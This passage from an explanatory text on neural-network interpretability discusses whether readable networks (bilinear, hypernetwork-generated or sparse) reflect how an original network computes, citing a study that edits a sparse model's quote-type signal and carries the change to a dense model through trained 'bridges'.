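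The write-up cautions that the networks had only one hidden layer, that the tasks are far more regular than language, and that the comparison used one modulus and one circle size. The main figures also come from one random start, though others gave similar results. The exact table of input pairs is an advantage of bilinear layers, but these measurements are weak evidence that training makes the table simpler.

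### Whether a reading applies to the original network

An analyst who will use the readable network itself can accept what its connections show, along with the loss of accuracy. If the purpose is to explain an existing network, a serious objection is that the readable one may produce the same outputs in a different way.

*Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks* (2023) compares two networks that add up the absolute values of 16 numbers. The first was readable and came from a hypernetwork, which generates the weights of other networks, while the second came from ordinary training and was much harder to interpret. The paper tentatively suggests that some of the second network's hidden units each serve one input and the rest connect to all 16 with weights of random sign and varying strength, so a correct description of the first network's wiring would be wrong for the second.

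Starting from the original network's weights doesn't remove the problem. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) presents evidence that further training on a small amount of data can turn existing language models into bilinear ones that perform well, but further training alone can change a network's internals. In Zhang's classifier, it altered several measures of single units about as much as pruning did.

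Gao and colleagues tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one by training "bridges", maps that convert each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for quote type from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single closing quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary.

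The same test is practical for a small classifier. The analyst fits a map between the hidden activities of the two networks, uses it to change one feature in the original network, and checks whether that network's outputs change as the interpretation predicts. If they do, that is evidence that the original network uses the feature, but the analyst still has to examine its input weights to find out how it computes the feature.
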